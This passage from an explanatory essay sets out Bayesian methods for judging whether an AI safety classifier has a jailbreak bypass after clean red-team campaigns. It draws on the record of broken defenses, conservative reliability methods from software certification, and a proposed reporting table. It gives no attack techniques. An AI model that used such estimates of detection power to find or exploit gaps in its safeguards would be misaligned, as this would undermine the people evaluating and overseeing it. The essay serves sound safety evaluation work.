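A fixed list of prompts is closer to a set of separate trials, but it can still be weak evidence. In one of Kaur's examples, a model passes all 520 prompts, and its rate of harmful answers is either one in 1,000 or one in 2,000. The clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. A factor like that would lower a 93% starting probability to 91%. Passing 138 prompts would halve the odds if the two rates were one in 100 and one in 200, so static tests are useful for common failures.

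After one clean campaign, the average value of d, the chance that a campaign finds a bypass if one exists, is enough to update the odds. After several, the uncertainty about d also matters. Suppose d is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, and two campaigns with the same d both find nothing. Someone who uses the average of 0.6 twice multiplies the odds of a bypass by 0.16. The correct factor is the average of 0.7² and 0.1², which is 0.25, so a reader who started at 93% should end at 76% instead of 68%. The second clean result is weaker evidence than the first because, if a bypass exists, the first already suggests that the testers are weak.

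The record of broken defenses is evidence about d as well as p. Most of the twelve defenses had passed their designers' own tests, so those tests missed bypasses. A reader who had assumed 90% detection power for a similar test might lower it to 50%, which raises her final estimate from 57% to 87% in the first row of the table. She can legitimately use the same history for both p and d because it provides evidence of how often defenses have a bypass and how often tests miss one.

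Other ways of using the record twice are mistakes. Defenses are usually published only after passing their designers' tests, so a 93% break rate among published defenses is already the rate for defenses that passed. If a new safeguard has passed the same kind of test, lowering the 93% for that reason would count the test twice. The update should include only evidence that the earlier defenses lacked, such as the results of a long testing campaign by outside experts. The published record also makes designers' tests look less effective than they are, because defenses in which the tests expose a fatal weakness often go unpublished.

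The formula already includes the chance that the testers missed a bypass, and a pessimist would need separate evidence to raise that chance. It would also be circular to assume that a bypass exists, conclude that the testers missed it, and ignore their result for that reason.

### Whether any safeguard could be perfect

Beta(1,1) assigns zero probability to the claim that every safeguard in the class has a bypass, because it allows p to be very close to 1 but almost certainly not exactly 1. Many pessimists believe something like that claim. Suppose a reader gives it a 50% chance and otherwise starts from Beta(1,1). After twelve breaks in twelve, she should be 99.5% sure that the next safeguard has a bypass. If a campaign with 90% detection power then finds no bypass, her probability falls only to 95%, compared with 57% in the table. One safeguard proven to have no bypass would refute the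 universal claim, but a clean campaign against a chatbot's safeguards doesn't prove that no bypass exists.

The opposite claim, that a system may have no faults at all, matters in certifying software for nuclear plants and aircraft, where testers expect to see no failures and have to decide how much confidence a failure-free test justifies. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that experts can rarely state a complete prior. An expert might say only that he is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000. Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and the paper's method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses the one that gives the worst answer.

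If the expert has confidence 1 − x that the failure rate is below y, the worst prior before testing puts all of that confidence exactly at y and the remaining doubt on certain failure. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

$$x+y-xy,$$

or about 1.05% in the example. After 50 demands without a failure, the bound falls to 0.057%, and after 1,000 to 0.0504%. But it can never fall below 0.05%, however long the software runs, because the worst-case prior gives no probability to anything better.

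That limit disappears if the expert gives some probability to the software having no faults. Suppose he is 90% confident that the failure rate is below one in 2,000. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the bound is 0.054% if he gives no probability to the software being fault-free, and 0.0039% if his entire 90% is confidence that it is.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use the same idea to predict how long software will run without failing. In the notation used here, if a faulty system fails on each demand with probability q, the chance of surviving n demands is

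$$(1-p)+p(1-q)^n.$$

The second term shrinks toward zero as n grows, but the first does not. With p at 0.73 and q at one in 1,000, a system has about a 54% chance of surviving 1,000 demands, and its chance of surviving any number of them never falls below 27%. If p is 1, every system fails eventually and the only uncertainty is how long it takes, which is how people who measure effort see safeguards. To estimate the first term, which is also a base rate, Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 similarly checked systems would ever fail, or counting how many have.

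The possibility that a safeguard is perfect deserves weight only for some systems. Bishop and colleagues think an expert can plausibly believe software is perfect when it has a very simple function, a simple design and some formal verification. A filter that blocks any response containing a specified password might meet those conditions, but a trained classifier doesn't. For classifiers, it is better to define a bypass as one that stated attackers could find with a stated budget, so that a safeguard can be sound without being perfect.

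Zhao and colleagues applied the conservative method to self-driving cars and found that it can be stricter or more lenient than the usual one. To be 95% confident that a car is as safe as human drivers, a standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. The conservative method requires 476 million if the assessor starts with 10% confidence that the car has met a goal of being a hundred times safer than humans, and 69 million if she starts with 90%. This starting confidence needs to be justified because it can replace hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

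Their results for updated cars are a warning to anyone who retrains classifiers. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If she is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles, and if she is 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because she was strongly confident in the old version before it was tested but is only moderately confident that the new one is at least as safe.

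These figures don't apply to safeguards, because driving tests sample ordinary conditions, while an attacker searches for inputs that make the safeguard fail. A million harmless conversations would be almost no evidence that a safeguard could withstand a skilled attacker. Even for ordinary software, Salako and Muhammad (2025) note in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that small departures from independence between demands can change the results significantly.

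They also stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. A prior that gives the worst answer to one question may give a reassuring answer to another, and Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing it errs toward optimism. For example, assuming that testers find nearly every bug is cautious when planning how many reports the staff must handle, but reckless when interpreting a test campaign that found none.

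### What to report with the number

Readers can check a probability only if they know what went into it. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. She proposes a form with 22 entries for every clean red-team result. An estimate of whether a safeguard has a bypass needs fewer entries, which the table fills in for an imaginary classifier using the three weighted sources from earlier.

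| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | One strategy that answers all eight test questions at half detail or better, within reach of an expert team working for six months |
| Reference classes and counts | Image defenses, 7 of 9; language-model defenses, 12 of 12; earlier classifier-guarded versions, 4 of 7 |
| Differences in definition | Only the last class was scored by universal jailbreaks |
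| Weights, with reasons | 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, for increasing similarity in purpose and attacker access |
| Correction for dependence | None, because the low weights already allow for it |
| Starting probability | 69% |
| New evidence | One outside campaign that found nothing, of a kind the earlier defenses had not faced |
| Detection power | 60%, from a positive control; plausible range 30% to 80% |
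| Final probability | 47% |
| Sensitivity range | 20% to 90% |

The low end of the range uses only the earlier versions, which gives a starting probability of 56%, and assumes 80% detection power. The high end uses only the twelve language-model defenses, at full weight, and assumes 30% detection power. Someone who wants a conservative figure should report the 90%, but the whole range should be reported if the aim is to test how much the assumptions matter. The developer should choose the definition, classes and weights before the campaign starts, because it would otherwise be easy to find a combination that gives a reassuring answer.
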